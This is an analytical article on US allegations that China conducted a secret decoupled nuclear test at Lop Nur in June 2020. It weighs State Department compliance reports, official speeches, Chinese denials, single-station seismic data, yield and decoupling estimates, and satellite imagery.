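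The State Department prepares the compliance report with the agreement of the US intelligence agencies and in consultation with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019), a Washington group that favours arms control. An official's speech does not have to go through that process, though agencies may well clear it first.

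The report also sorts its charges into three categories, which Rebecca Hersman describes in CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* (2020): findings that a state has broken a legal obligation, judgments about whether it has kept a political commitment, and areas of concern in which the department cannot reach a conclusion. The public editions never went further than listing Chinese nuclear testing as an area of concern.

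### Lop Nur in the compliance reports

The public US allegations began on 29 May 2019 with a speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, by Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He said that China was possibly preparing to operate its test site year-round and was using explosive containment chambers.

In August the U.S. State Department (2019) wrote that this information and China's lack of transparency "raise questions" about whether China was keeping to the zero-yield standard. It added that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" and left the details to a classified version.

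The phrase "tests or experiments" covers subcritical experiments, so China could have done everything that sentence describes without breaking its moratorium. The department was more direct about Russia in the same report. It assessed that Russia "has not adhered" to its moratorium as the United States understands it, and that Russian tests had created nuclear yield.

The U.S. State Department also conceded that American efforts in the 1990s had not produced a documented agreement among the five nuclear powers on what counts as a nuclear explosion. It maintained that senior officials of all five, including China, had confirmed the zero-yield reading in official statements, but quoted none of them. The concession matters because the moratorium is China's own promise, which the department was judging by an American definition.

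The 2020 edition gave the fullest list of grounds. It cited a high level of activity at Lop Nur throughout 2019, possible preparation for year-round operation, the use of containment chambers and extensive excavation. The department wrote that these activities, together with the interrupted station data, "raise concerns".

Each of the grounds fits a lawful programme as well as an unlawful one. Subcritical experiments, which the treaty allows, and very low-yield nuclear tests, which it bans, both need tunnels, and both can use a containment chamber, a strong vessel that holds in blast and debris. Work through the winter suggests that China was doing more, but it doesn't show what the extra activity was.

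The Wall Street Journal broke the story under a headline about possible Chinese testing. The Diplomat's *What’s Behind US ‘Concerns’ About Possible Chinese Nuclear Testing?* said the department's report was not an accusation, because the evidence was circumstantial and the wording on Russia was again stronger. It added that the department almost certainly had more intelligence behind its concern, but had still not accused China directly.

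The State Department dropped most of these allegations a year later. Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, compared the April 2021 edition, the first under President Joe Biden, with earlier ones. The department still cited possible year-round operation and the lack of transparency, but no longer mentioned the chambers, the excavation, the blocked data or the probable tests or experiments of 2018.

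The 2021 edition covered 2020, the year of the alleged test. The department suspended its concern about Russia's activities, saying the pandemic might have curtailed them that year. It kept its concern about China but did not publicly mention any event in June.

| Edition | Year covered | Public wording on Chinese testing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 2018 | Activities "raise questions"; probable "tests or experiments" |
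| April 2020 | 2019 | Five grounds that "raise concerns" |
| April 2021 | 2020 | Concern about year-round operation and lack of transparency |
| 2022 | 2021 | No new issue; concerns remain about Lop Nur |
| 2023 | 2022 | No new issue; concerns remain about China's adherence |
| 2024 | 2023 | No new issue; the United States "remains concerned" |
| April 2025 | 2024 | No mention of tests like those alleged in 2026 |

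The entry for 2022 comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, and the one for 2025 from TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026). The U.S. State Department (2023) attributed its remaining concern to a lack of transparency. The U.S. State Department (2024) added a reference to "previously identified adherence issues" in China and Russia. That wording was a little strong for China, since the earlier public reports had raised only questions and concerns about it. At a meeting on 6 November 2023, American officials also asked China to be more open about nuclear weapons.

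It is hard to tell why the reports dropped these grounds. The Biden administration may have doubted them or preferred to say less in public. Each edition covers a single year, so a missing item may mean only that nobody saw the activity again. The 2023 and 2024 editions also explicitly limit their "no new issue" statement to the unclassified text, so a classified annex may have recorded the June 2020 event all along.

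### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had instructed the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, citing their testing programmes as the reason. The United States last carried out an explosive nuclear test in 1992. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) note in *Nuclear Testing* that it was at first unclear whether he meant explosions or more tests of missiles and other delivery systems.

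Other governments took the more alarming reading seriously. President Vladimir Putin ordered his military to develop options for resuming tests, though his spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States tested. Chinese officials reaffirmed their own moratorium and denied having the secret programme that the United States had hinted at, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026).

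That autumn the United States also cast the only vote against a resolution on the test ban treaty in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. American diplomats said their government was not pursuing ratification and could not support calls for the treaty's entry into force. The administration therefore had less reason than its predecessors to worry about damaging the treaty when it accused other countries.

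New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last such treaty, and it had never covered China. AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted any successor to include China, which has publicly rejected a three-way negotiation.

### The speeches of February 2026

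Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the next day. Most of his speech was about New START. He argued that the treaty had restrained the United States while Russia built weapons outside its terms and China expanded its arsenal without limits, and he predicted that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. He turned to testing only towards the end, introducing it as another "disparity" (DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*).

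He said the US government was aware that China "has conducted nuclear explosive tests". He also said China was preparing for tests with intended yields in the hundreds of tons. He alleged that the Chinese army had concealed its tests, using decoupling, because it recognised that they violated test ban commitments. He said one such test, on 22 June 2020, had produced a nuclear yield.

DiNanno spoke of "tests" but dated only one, and he gave no yield or evidence for it. He also said that Trump's phrase "an equal basis", used more than three months earlier, had referred to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' moratoria. On this account, Trump had the accusation in mind before the public learned of it.

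*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. The department's April 2025 compliance report had not mentioned any such test, but ten months later one of its senior officials stated as fact that one had taken place.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary under DiNanno, said at the Hudson Institute on 17 February that the event happened at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time with a magnitude of 2.75, and he called it a "yield-producing" nuclear test, Brumfiel reports. He also said it was meant to improve China's ability to fight a nuclear war, according to The Washington Times (2026).

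On 23 February, at the Conference on Disarmament, Yeaw described the signal, recorded at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, as a "probable explosion" and ruled out an earthquake or mining. This claim was weaker than the one he had made six days earlier, because an explosion need not be nuclear. If both statements reflect the same intelligence, the conclusion that the explosion was a nuclear test must rest on something other than the seismic record.

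Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he called these details newly declassified. He also acknowledged that some governments might not fully trust American assessments and said he believed more information would come.

Of the five claims, the claim that China is preparing for tests of hundreds of tons would matter most militarily. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, an experiment just above the point where a chain reaction sustains itself would help with safety, some problems in computer codes and certain simple fission weapons. Tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help engineers improve implosion designs, check some untested ones and prove compact weapons. Such tests would be useful to China if it wanted lighter warheads, especially since about half of its declared tests took place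 in the atmosphere. The only public support for the claim that preparations are under way is this motive and the visible construction at the site.

Yeaw repeated the general charge on 29 April at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in New York, saying that China "has even conducted yield-producing nuclear tests" (Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). He again referred to tests in the plural and gave no dates. By August he was arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing (Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

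### China's denials and its countercharge

China has denied every version of the allegation. When the 2019 report came out, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said the United States had no right to lecture others after leaving a missile treaty with Russia and the nuclear deal with Iran (TASS (2019)). In April 2020 his colleague Zhao Lijian dismissed the allegations as "groundless", according to Tate (2020).

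In February 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington did not directly answer questions about the alleged June 2020 test. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, restated China's testing moratorium and its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, according to Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Pact Expires*, which cites the Washington Post. On 11 February the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless". He said that the United States was fabricating pretexts to resume its own tests and urged it to renew the five nuclear powers' commitment to their moratoria.

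After Yeaw published the time and magnitude, China again denied a test but did not comment on the seismic events, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira. It accused the United States of "political manipulation" and of avoiding its own duty to disarm.

These denials are weak evidence, because a government that had tested in secret would also have denied it. China has also given a false account of a test before, when it first suggested that its October 1993 explosion was an earthquake. It soon admitted the truth, but it was still testing openly then, and admitting to a secret test now would do it far more harm.

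China's silence about the events of 22 June 2020 is slightly more informative. If the cause was harmless, such as a tunnel collapse or a conventional explosion, Chinese officials could have said so and embarrassed Washington. But China seldom discusses its test site, and an explanation would have led to more questions, so the silence is a reason for suspicion and little more.

China's countercharge, that the United States is using the accusation to justify its own testing, has better support than China's denial. Trump announced his testing plan before any official had publicly accused China of a particular test, and DiNanno then used that accusation to explain the plan. Yeaw's argument in August was close to the one Lin had predicted in February, except that Yeaw presented the Chinese tests as real. As early as 2020, Hersman wrote that people in the arms control field feared the US government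 would use the compliance reports to justify its own supercritical tests (CSIS).

Lin's version still leaves out a good deal. Ashley raised his suspicions more than six years before Trump's announcement, and the Biden administration, which was not trying to resume testing, kept the concern about China in its reports. The United States may also have wanted China to negotiate. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026) reported that an American delegation was due to meet the Chinese delegation in Geneva the day after Yeaw's speech there. In April Yeaw said that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals, including on nuclear testing, and that both had shown some willingness to discuss them.

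A government may use a true allegation as a pretext, so we cannot tell from its motive whether the alleged event happened.

### Weighing a claim when the intelligence is secret

DiNanno's claims differ in how much outsiders could check, and it helps to take them apart.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What the officials made public in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020 | Seismic records | Time, magnitude, station |
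| It was an explosion | Seismic records, if clear enough | Yeaw's reading of the signal |
| It was nuclear | Leaked radioactive gas, or intelligence from inside the programme | Assertion |
| China used decoupling | Knowledge of the cavity | Assertion |
| The army knew that it was breaking commitments | Intercepted messages or a human source | Assertion |
| China is preparing tests of hundreds of tons | Images, intercepted messages or a human source | Assertion |

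The claim about the army's knowledge matters most to the legal argument. If Chinese officers did hide their tests because they thought them forbidden, China could hardly defend itself with a narrower definition of "nuclear explosion". American intelligence would need access to what the officers wrote or said to know their reasons. An agency with such a source would want to protect it, so secrecy does not show that the evidence is missing, but it would also help an official who had overstated the evidence.

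There are reasonable grounds for trusting the officials. They gave a specific minute, a magnitude and the name of a station in the treaty's own network. Other governments receive that network's data, so a crude invention would have been easy to expose. A former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified the information about the 2020 test, which suggests that somebody reviewed it before DiNanno spoke. The State Department had also been cautious about China during Trump's first term, even though its leaders were already hostile to Beijing, which makes the accusation harder to dismiss.

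*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, dates the intelligence assessments to the Biden administration and notes that members of Congress with access to them have not disputed them. From this it infers that the agencies had high confidence in their conclusions. If that dating is right, the claim would not have originated with the officials who now find it useful. The inference from Congress's silence is weaker, since members who see classified material can rarely discuss it and had had only days to respond.

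Neither DiNanno's speech nor his deputy's published details gave a level of confidence or named the agencies that agreed. When the Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of nuclear testing in 2019, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019) noted that the agency's statement also did not make clear whether other agencies shared the view or how sure anyone was. The association suspected that political appointees might be reinterpreting old data. The same could be true of DiNanno's allegation, which concerned an event that was more than five years old when he announced it.

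The compliance reports are a further reason for caution. Five editions appeared between the alleged test and the speech, and none publicly recorded a test. American officials may have been protecting a source, they may have needed a long time to analyze the evidence, or they may have decided in 2025 or 2026 to accept weaker evidence than before. Knowing when they reached their assessment would help to choose between these explanations, but TWZ noted on the day of the speech that this was unclear.

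Political pressure has affected these reports before. According to Hersman, the State Department had to rewrite the whole 2019 edition after critics attacked the April version for its politicised tone and disproportionate attention to Iran. The August text on Lop Nur comes from the corrected version. The episode shows that the process can go wrong, but also that people inside and outside it can correct the mistakes, and a speech gets less of that scrutiny.

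PISM reports that other governments had not confirmed the allegation by 17 February. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected that the non-aligned states, a large group at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, would certainly refuse to criticise China on the strength of American claims. Some of that reluctance is political, since the group has also been slow to criticise Russia for openly revoking its ratification of the test ban treaty.

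On balance, the speeches add to the evidence in the compliance reports that China carried out a forbidden experiment, but they add less than their confident wording implies. The general suspicion deserves some weight because it has lasted through three presidential terms under two parties. The specific claim about 22 June 2020 depends on statements by two officials with a policy to defend and on a seismic signal that others can examine.

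The US government could strengthen its case without exposing a source. It could list the June 2020 test as a finding in a compliance report, with the intelligence agencies' agreement and a stated level of confidence. An ally with its own access to the intelligence, such as Britain, could also say publicly whether it agrees.

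## The seismic signal of 22 June 2020

Outsiders can check one part of the American case, a weak tremor at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time on 22 June 2020 that Yeaw put at magnitude 2.75. Natural earthquakes of about that size happen more than a thousand times a day worldwide, and people seldom feel them. Seismologists in several countries have studied the record and agree fairly well on what the instruments picked up, but not on what caused it.

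### What the instruments recorded

A station near Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, recorded the signal. ThePrint, an Indian news site, identifies the station as PS23, part of the test ban treaty's primary seismic network.

On 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) reported no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test and said that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February, the day Yeaw published the time, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected two very small events at 9:18, twelve seconds apart. It gave approximate coordinates for each and said that the data alone could not show the cause with confidence.

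Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, finds the change hard to explain and suspects some contact between Washington and Vienna. A simpler explanation is that the CTBTO's analysts knew where in the raw record to look only after Yeaw had named the minute. They normally list an event in their reviewed bulletin only if at least three primary stations detected it, and apparently only one station detected this event. The two statements are compatible, though the public could not have told from the first that the network had picked up anything.

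NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the signal independently. According to Liang, it reported on 19 February that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. It added that small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

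Yeaw told the Hudson Institute that the source was almost certainly "a singular explosion", as Brumfiel reports, but the CTBTO counted two events.

A larger, magnitude 4.2 event that day is unrelated to the accusation. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre lists it in northern Xinjiang at 10:38, more than an hour after the disputed signal and nearly 300 kilometres north-west of the test site (EMSC, 2020).

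### How well one station can locate an event

The Makanchi station is an array, so its records show which direction the waves came from. The distance comes from the delay between the fast compressional waves (P waves) and the slower shear waves (S waves). At this range an error of one second in that delay moves the estimated source by about ten kilometres. Explosions produce weak S waves, so the S-wave arrival would be especially hard to time if the event was an explosion.

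Errors in direction matter even more. A table in NORSAR (1994) shows errors of about 1 to 17 degrees at six European arrays for the Chinese nuclear test of 10 June 1994, although that explosion produced waves roughly 900 times larger than a magnitude 2.75 event would. NORSAR's first automatic location was 290 kilometres from the position in the standard catalogue, and a rerun brought it to within 10 kilometres. Makanchi is much closer to Lop Nur than those arrays are, but even there an error of 6 degrees would move the source by about 75 kilometres.

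The CTBTO's two points are about 95 and 110 kilometres from the catalogue position of the 1994 test. The location errors are too large for these points to show that the events took place outside the test site, and this record alone is not enough to support Yeaw's claim that the source was at Lop Nur. The uncertainty would have mattered even if the treaty had been in force, because its protocol limits an on-site inspection to an area of 1,000 square kilometres that is no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The CTBTO's two points are about 59 kilometres apart.

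Using more stations improves location estimates less than one might expect. For the larger event at 10:38, EMSC used 17 stations and the CTBTO's bulletin used 19 P-wave arrivals, yet their estimates of its location differ by more than 40 kilometres.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault. The sideways movement produces strong S waves and surface waves, which travel along the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so it produces a strong P wave and comparatively little else. Dengler (2026), in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, recalls putting a recording of each in the final exam of her introductory earthquake course, and most students could tell which was the explosion.

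Small events are harder to identify. Surface waves from a magnitude 2.75 event are usually too weak to measure at 720 kilometres, so analysts cannot use the comparison that works best for large tests. They compare P and S waves at high frequencies instead, which is the feature NORSAR noticed.

One station cannot settle the matter this way, because an earthquake's S waves are strong in some directions from the fault and almost vanish in others. A station in a weak direction can record an earthquake that looks like an explosion. Stations on several sides of the source would show the difference and help to measure the source's depth. A source 20 kilometres down would have to be natural, since nobody can dig that deep.

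The best remedy is to compare the record with those of earlier events from the same area. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) did this in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* for a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site. They found that its waves resembled those of past earthquakes there more than those of past nuclear tests. Its waves were about a hundred times larger than the 2020 signal, and stations across central Asia recorded it. Nobody has published such a comparison for the 22 June 2020 signal.

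Mine blasts raise a different problem because they are also explosions. Mining engineers usually fire many small charges with short delays between them, which spreads out the signal, but a single large charge can produce a signal much like a test's. The time of day fits either a mine blast or a test, since 9:18 GMT is 17:18 in Beijing and mid-afternoon by the sun in Xinjiang.

Even if an explosion at Lop Nur were confirmed, it might not have been nuclear. PISM says American analysts could have misread a powerful conventional blast or a lawful experiment without a chain reaction. Radioactive gas or particles could rule out a conventional blast, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any.

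### The yield if the explosion was fully coupled

Suppose that the event was an explosion, with the charge packed tightly into the rock so that its force passed straight into the ground. Seismologists call such an explosion fully coupled. The usual way to estimate its yield is a formula fitted to past tests. Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine published a widely used one in 1992 for the Soviet Union's test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

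m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here *m* is the magnitude of the body waves and *Y* is the yield in thousands of tons of TNT (kilotons). For the 2020 signal:

- 2.75 = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y
- log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27
- Y = 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons

Osugi quotes NORSAR's estimate of 3 to 15 tons. Ben Dando, who heads seismology and verification at NORSAR, gave Brumfiel a rougher estimate of perhaps tens of tons.

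The formula has several weaknesses here. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude, which is quite possible with one station, changes the yield by a factor of 2.5. The constant 4.45 also depends on the rock beneath the test site. For Nevada, where hotter rock at depth absorbs more of the waves, seismologists use a constant about 0.4 lower, which would raise the estimate to about 18 tons. The formula also comes from tests of a kiloton or more, so a yield of a few tons is far outside its range.

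The formula's slope is probably steeper in that lower range. Simple theory predicts that for small explosions the waves grow in direct proportion to the yield, which would raise the slope from 0.75 to 1. The same magnitude then gives 20 tons. A fair estimate for a fully coupled explosion is therefore 5 to 20 tons, and the fourfold difference comes entirely from the choice of formula.

### The CTBTO's threshold and how templates lower it

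By the same formula, a fully coupled explosion of 500 tons has a magnitude of about 4.2. The 2020 signal was some thirty times weaker than that. The network can therefore record events far below its 500-ton threshold, but it cannot reliably identify them everywhere in the world. Floyd (2026) said in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, his speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, that the system registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of all of them, "at least not with today's technology". He added that the technology to improve it exists, at a cost.

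In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov, who co-wrote the handbook chapter on the CTBTO's network, checked how complete the network's catalogue is around Lop Nur. He counted more than 5,000 events in a wide area around the site between 2003 and 2025. The catalogue seems to include nearly everything above magnitude 4.0, which corresponds to a fully coupled explosion of about 250 tons. Below that, it misses more and more real events as magnitude falls.

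The standard software looks for a sudden rise in energy by comparing the average over a short window with the average over a longer one. It reports a detection when the ratio passes a set level. This works for any kind of signal, but it misses waves no stronger than the background noise.

Template matching can find some of those. Two events a few kilometres apart produce nearly the same wiggles at a given station, because the waves follow nearly the same path. An analyst slides the recording of a known event along the new data, looking for stretches of the same shape. Kitov says the method can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. The threshold may be even lower at former test sites. Liang cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that templates from known tests might reveal new explosions down to a few tons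 or less.

Kitov applied the method to the days from 21 to 23 June 2020. He used the date of the disputed signal but not its time, 9:18, and took 76 earlier events in the region as templates. His software found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, a day for which the CTBTO's bulletin listed only the one at 10:38. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 GMT, which Kitov took as a sign that most came from mining or other industrial work. He did not match any of them to the disputed signal, and analysts would still have to check each one by hand.

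Kitov's search was also poorly suited to finding a secret test. The templates came from the CTBTO's bulletin since 2003, and China has declared no test since 1996, so they were presumably recordings of earthquakes and mine blasts. For a station at this distance, a template must come from within several kilometres of the event sought, but he chose his from a grid with points 1.5 degrees (well over 100 kilometres) apart. The search could easily have missed an explosion in a tunnel at Lop Nur. Recordings of the Chinese tests of the 1990s would make better templates, if stations that recorded them are still working in the same places.

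### Salmon, Sterling and the physics of decoupling

In the 1960s the United States tried decoupling, the method it now accuses China of using. In October 1964 it exploded a 5.3-kiloton device, called Salmon, 828 metres down in a salt dome in Mississippi. The explosion left a nearly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. In December 1966 the United States exploded a second device, the 380-ton Sterling, in the middle of that cavity.

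A coupled explosion vaporises the rock around it and crushes a much larger volume further out. The crushed rock is pushed outward permanently, which drives strong seismic waves. In a cavity, the energy first spreads through the air, so the pressure on the walls is far lower. If it is low enough, the rock deforms slightly and springs back without breaking. Sterling's waves were about 70 times weaker than those a coupled explosion of the same yield would have produced. Its 380 tons produced a signal like that of a coupled explosion of roughly 5 tons, close to the coupled estimate for the signal of 22 June 2020.

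Once a cavity is large enough for its walls to respond elastically, enlarging it further adds little muffling, because the signal then depends mainly on the total energy in the gas, which does not change with the cavity's size. The muffling is also weaker at high frequencies, so a nearby station has a better chance of detecting the explosion than a distant one.

No other experiment on record has exceeded Sterling's factor, according to the 2012 National Academies study that Liang cites. The study gives an expected factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov reports that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-shaped cavities achieved only 5 to 10, because a sphere is the most effective shape.

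The experiments behind such a factor measured the amplitude of the waves, which grows more slowly than yield in the formula above. To make up for waves 20 times weaker, the yield must therefore be larger by 20 to the power 1/0.75, or about 54 times. A simpler method multiplies the coupled yield of about 5 tons by the factor itself, which understates the yield needed. The table gives both results for the 2020 signal.

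| Cavity | Factor | Yield if the factor applies to yield | Yield if the factor applies to amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 tons | 5 tons |
| Tunnel-shaped | 5 to 10 | 27 to 54 tons | 46 to 120 tons |
| Large, in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 110 to 220 tons | 290 to 740 tons |
| Salt dome, as in Sterling | 70 | 380 tons | 1,560 tons |

Applying the factor to amplitude is better, because the factor describes a change in amplitude. This method also uses the formula at hundreds of tons, not far below the range for which Ringdal and his colleagues fitted it, whereas multiplying the coupled yield uses it at 5 tons. If the slope is 1 for small explosions, both methods give 400 to 800 tons for hard rock.

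A decoupled test in hard rock could thus have had a yield of several hundred tons and still produced this signal. Dando similarly told Brumfiel that a large cavity could hide an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. All these figures assume a cavity, but nothing in the published seismic data shows that there was one. If the event was an earthquake, the figures do not apply.

### Would the rock at Lop Nur allow it?

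The hard-rock rows of the table are the relevant ones for Lop Nur, because Liang reports that China carried out its tests in granite or other kinds of rock. The site is named after a dried-up salt lake, but a crust of salt on a lake bed is very different from a salt dome hundreds of metres thick, like the one used for Sterling.

Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for a cavity that would hide a one-kiloton explosion. The figure follows from the rule that the gas pressure in the cavity should not exceed the pressure from the weight of the rock above. One kiloton releases 4.2 trillion joules, which produces roughly 250 atmospheres in a sphere of that radius, with a volume of about 33,500 cubic metres. A kilometre of granite exerts about the same pressure.

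The cavity volume needed rises in proportion to the yield. For 300 tons, the low end of the amplitude estimate in hard rock, a sphere 13 metres in radius under a kilometre of rock would be enough, or about 10,000 cubic metres. A tunnel driven into a hillside may have only 300 metres of rock above it, and the cavity would then need three times the volume, with a radius of nearly 20 metres.

The size of the cavity does not rule out the American claim, because granite is strong enough for engineers to dig a space that large. Norway built an ice hockey hall 61 metres wide inside a mountain at Gjøvik for the 1994 Winter Olympics, though it is long and vaulted and lies close to the surface. China would have had to remove about 27,000 tonnes of rock for the smaller cavity or more than 80,000 for the larger one, and hide it from satellites.

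Keeping the gas in would be harder than digging. Granite has natural cracks, and blasting opens more. A coupled explosion melts rock, which traps many of the radioactive products, and the surrounding rock squeezes tight as it rebounds. A decoupled explosion melts and squeezes much less rock. Kitov points out that vaporised material may escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test even if the seismic signal is undetectable, and that thick salt is the best seal.

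The absence of any reported radioactive leak is weak evidence against a decoupled test in granite. China's radionuclide station at Lanzhou may measure only particles, and a small leak of gas could disperse before reaching any other station. A government that detected a leak with its own equipment might also not disclose it.

### The SWP study

Rombach (2026) makes the most forceful independent case for the accusation in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August by the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin. He concedes that the seismic evidence is not conclusive but argues that Germany should take seriously the possibility of a secret test. He multiplies a coupled yield of 10 tons, which he attributes to the US State Department, by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. The amplitude method, which applies the factor to amplitude rather than yield, gives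 290 to 740 tons for hard rock. His result overlaps only the lower part of that range, even though his starting figure is about twice the one from the Semipalatinsk formula.

Rombach relies on the twelve-second gap more than other analysts do. He suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. That is possible, but there is evidence against it. A cavity large enough for full decoupling keeps its walls intact, and the United States used the Mississippi cavity again after Sterling. A collapse would suggest that the cavity was too small or the rock too weak, so the muffling would have been less than the 20 to 40 times he assumes. Twelve seconds is also short compared with the roughly eight and a half minutes between North Korea's September 2017 test and the collapse that followed. And if the CTBTO's coordinates were right, the two events were too far apart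 to have happened in one cavity, though the location errors are too large for this to be strong evidence.

He also goes beyond what the seismologists have said by calling the two events "clearly distinguishable explosions" and placing them beneath the test site. The CTBTO said it could not assess their cause with confidence, and NORSAR said it could not pin down the location. Two small earthquakes in quick succession on the same fault would also produce a similar pair of signals, and the region has many earthquakes.

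Rombach's step from a large yield to a nuclear one has a similar weakness. He argues that 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical charges in lawful weapons experiments are smaller. They are smaller, but his yield estimate assumes that China used a cavity. Without one, the signal fits 5 to 20 tons, which a state can lawfully set off as chemical explosive. In October 2023 the United States set off a chemical charge equal to 16.3 tons of TNT under the Nevada desert, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). An unannounced Chinese blast of the same size would have looked suspicious from Kazakhstan.

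Rombach's stronger point is that Beijing could clear up much of the doubt but has not tried. Osugi mentions one way to do so, the treaty's confidence-building measures, under which states give notice of large chemical explosions. But these cover only explosions above 300 tons, so China would not have had to announce a charge of 5 or 20 tons even if the treaty had been in force.

Osugi, Dando and PISM are more cautious than Rombach, and their caution fits the data better. The event's ratio of P to S waves makes it somewhat more likely to have been an explosion than a random small tremor in the region would be. The ratio cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, and that part of the charge depends on intelligence the United States has not published. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether any such intelligence exists.

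### The American tunnel experiment

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the country's weapons laboratories, carried out a decoupled, non-nuclear explosion at its Nevada site. The agency announced the experiment the same day and said it would improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA 2026). Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* reports that the team used chemical explosives and radioactive tracers in P Tunnel to learn to detect the kind of explosion Washington accuses China of hiding. The tracers presumably stand in for the gases a nuclear test would release, so that scientists can follow how they move through the rock.

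In October, Sputnik quoted Matthew Napoli, a deputy head of the administration, as saying that a large charge had gone off in an artificial chamber 300 metres underground and that the experiment had produced a huge amount of seismic and geophysical data. Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, and its reports should be treated with caution.

According to KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*, the Energy Department said decoupling "can greatly muffle the signals" and stated as fact that China had used it in 2020. The Nevada experiment does not support that statement, because it took place seven months after the accusation and more than six years after the event. If anything, it suggests that American scientists still want better data on how decoupling works in rock. According to the 2012 study, a state trying to cheat would struggle to predict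 how much its cavity would muffle the signal. Analysts estimating the yield from the signal face the same difficulty.

The Nevada data could still help with the Chinese case. Because the charge size, chamber shape and rock type are known, scientists can measure how much the cavity weakened the waves and changed the ratio of P to S waves. They could then check whether the Makanchi recording looks more like a muffled explosion or a small earthquake. But the results need correcting before they are applied to a nuclear test, because chemical explosives produce a large mass of fairly cool gas, while a nuclear device heats the air to extreme temperatures. The rock between Lop Nur and Kazakhstan also differs from the rock under Nevada. The best correction for that would be a recording at Makanchi of a known explosion at Lop Nur, which only China can provide.

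## Satellite images of Lop Nur and access to the site

Commercial satellites photograph Lop Nur without China's permission, so Beijing has little control over this evidence. The images show a good deal of construction at the test site since 2017, but not what happens inside the tunnels. Finding that out would take instruments or inspectors close to the site, and in 2026 the United States and China began to discuss both.

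### Two images from 2020

To look for traces of the alleged test, CSIS compared two satellite images from the company Vantor, one taken on 26 March 2020 and the other on 25 June, three days after the event. Both cover the northern tunnel area, where China reportedly carried out underground tests with yields below 10,000 tons before its moratorium. The analysts, Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez, saw no significant change there, even at Tunnel 5, where others have noted a lot of activity since 2020.

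The comparison could show only what had changed between the two dates. If China had dug a cavity before 26 March, the heap of rock outside the tunnel would look the same in both images. Trucks and cables could have come and gone in the 91 days between the images. An explosion of 5 to 20 tons under hundreds of metres of rock would probably leave no mark on the surface. CSIS concedes that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in this area without leaving a visible sign. The images are evidence against China having dug a large cavity in the northern area that spring, because tens of thousands of tonnes of fresh rock would have been hard to miss.

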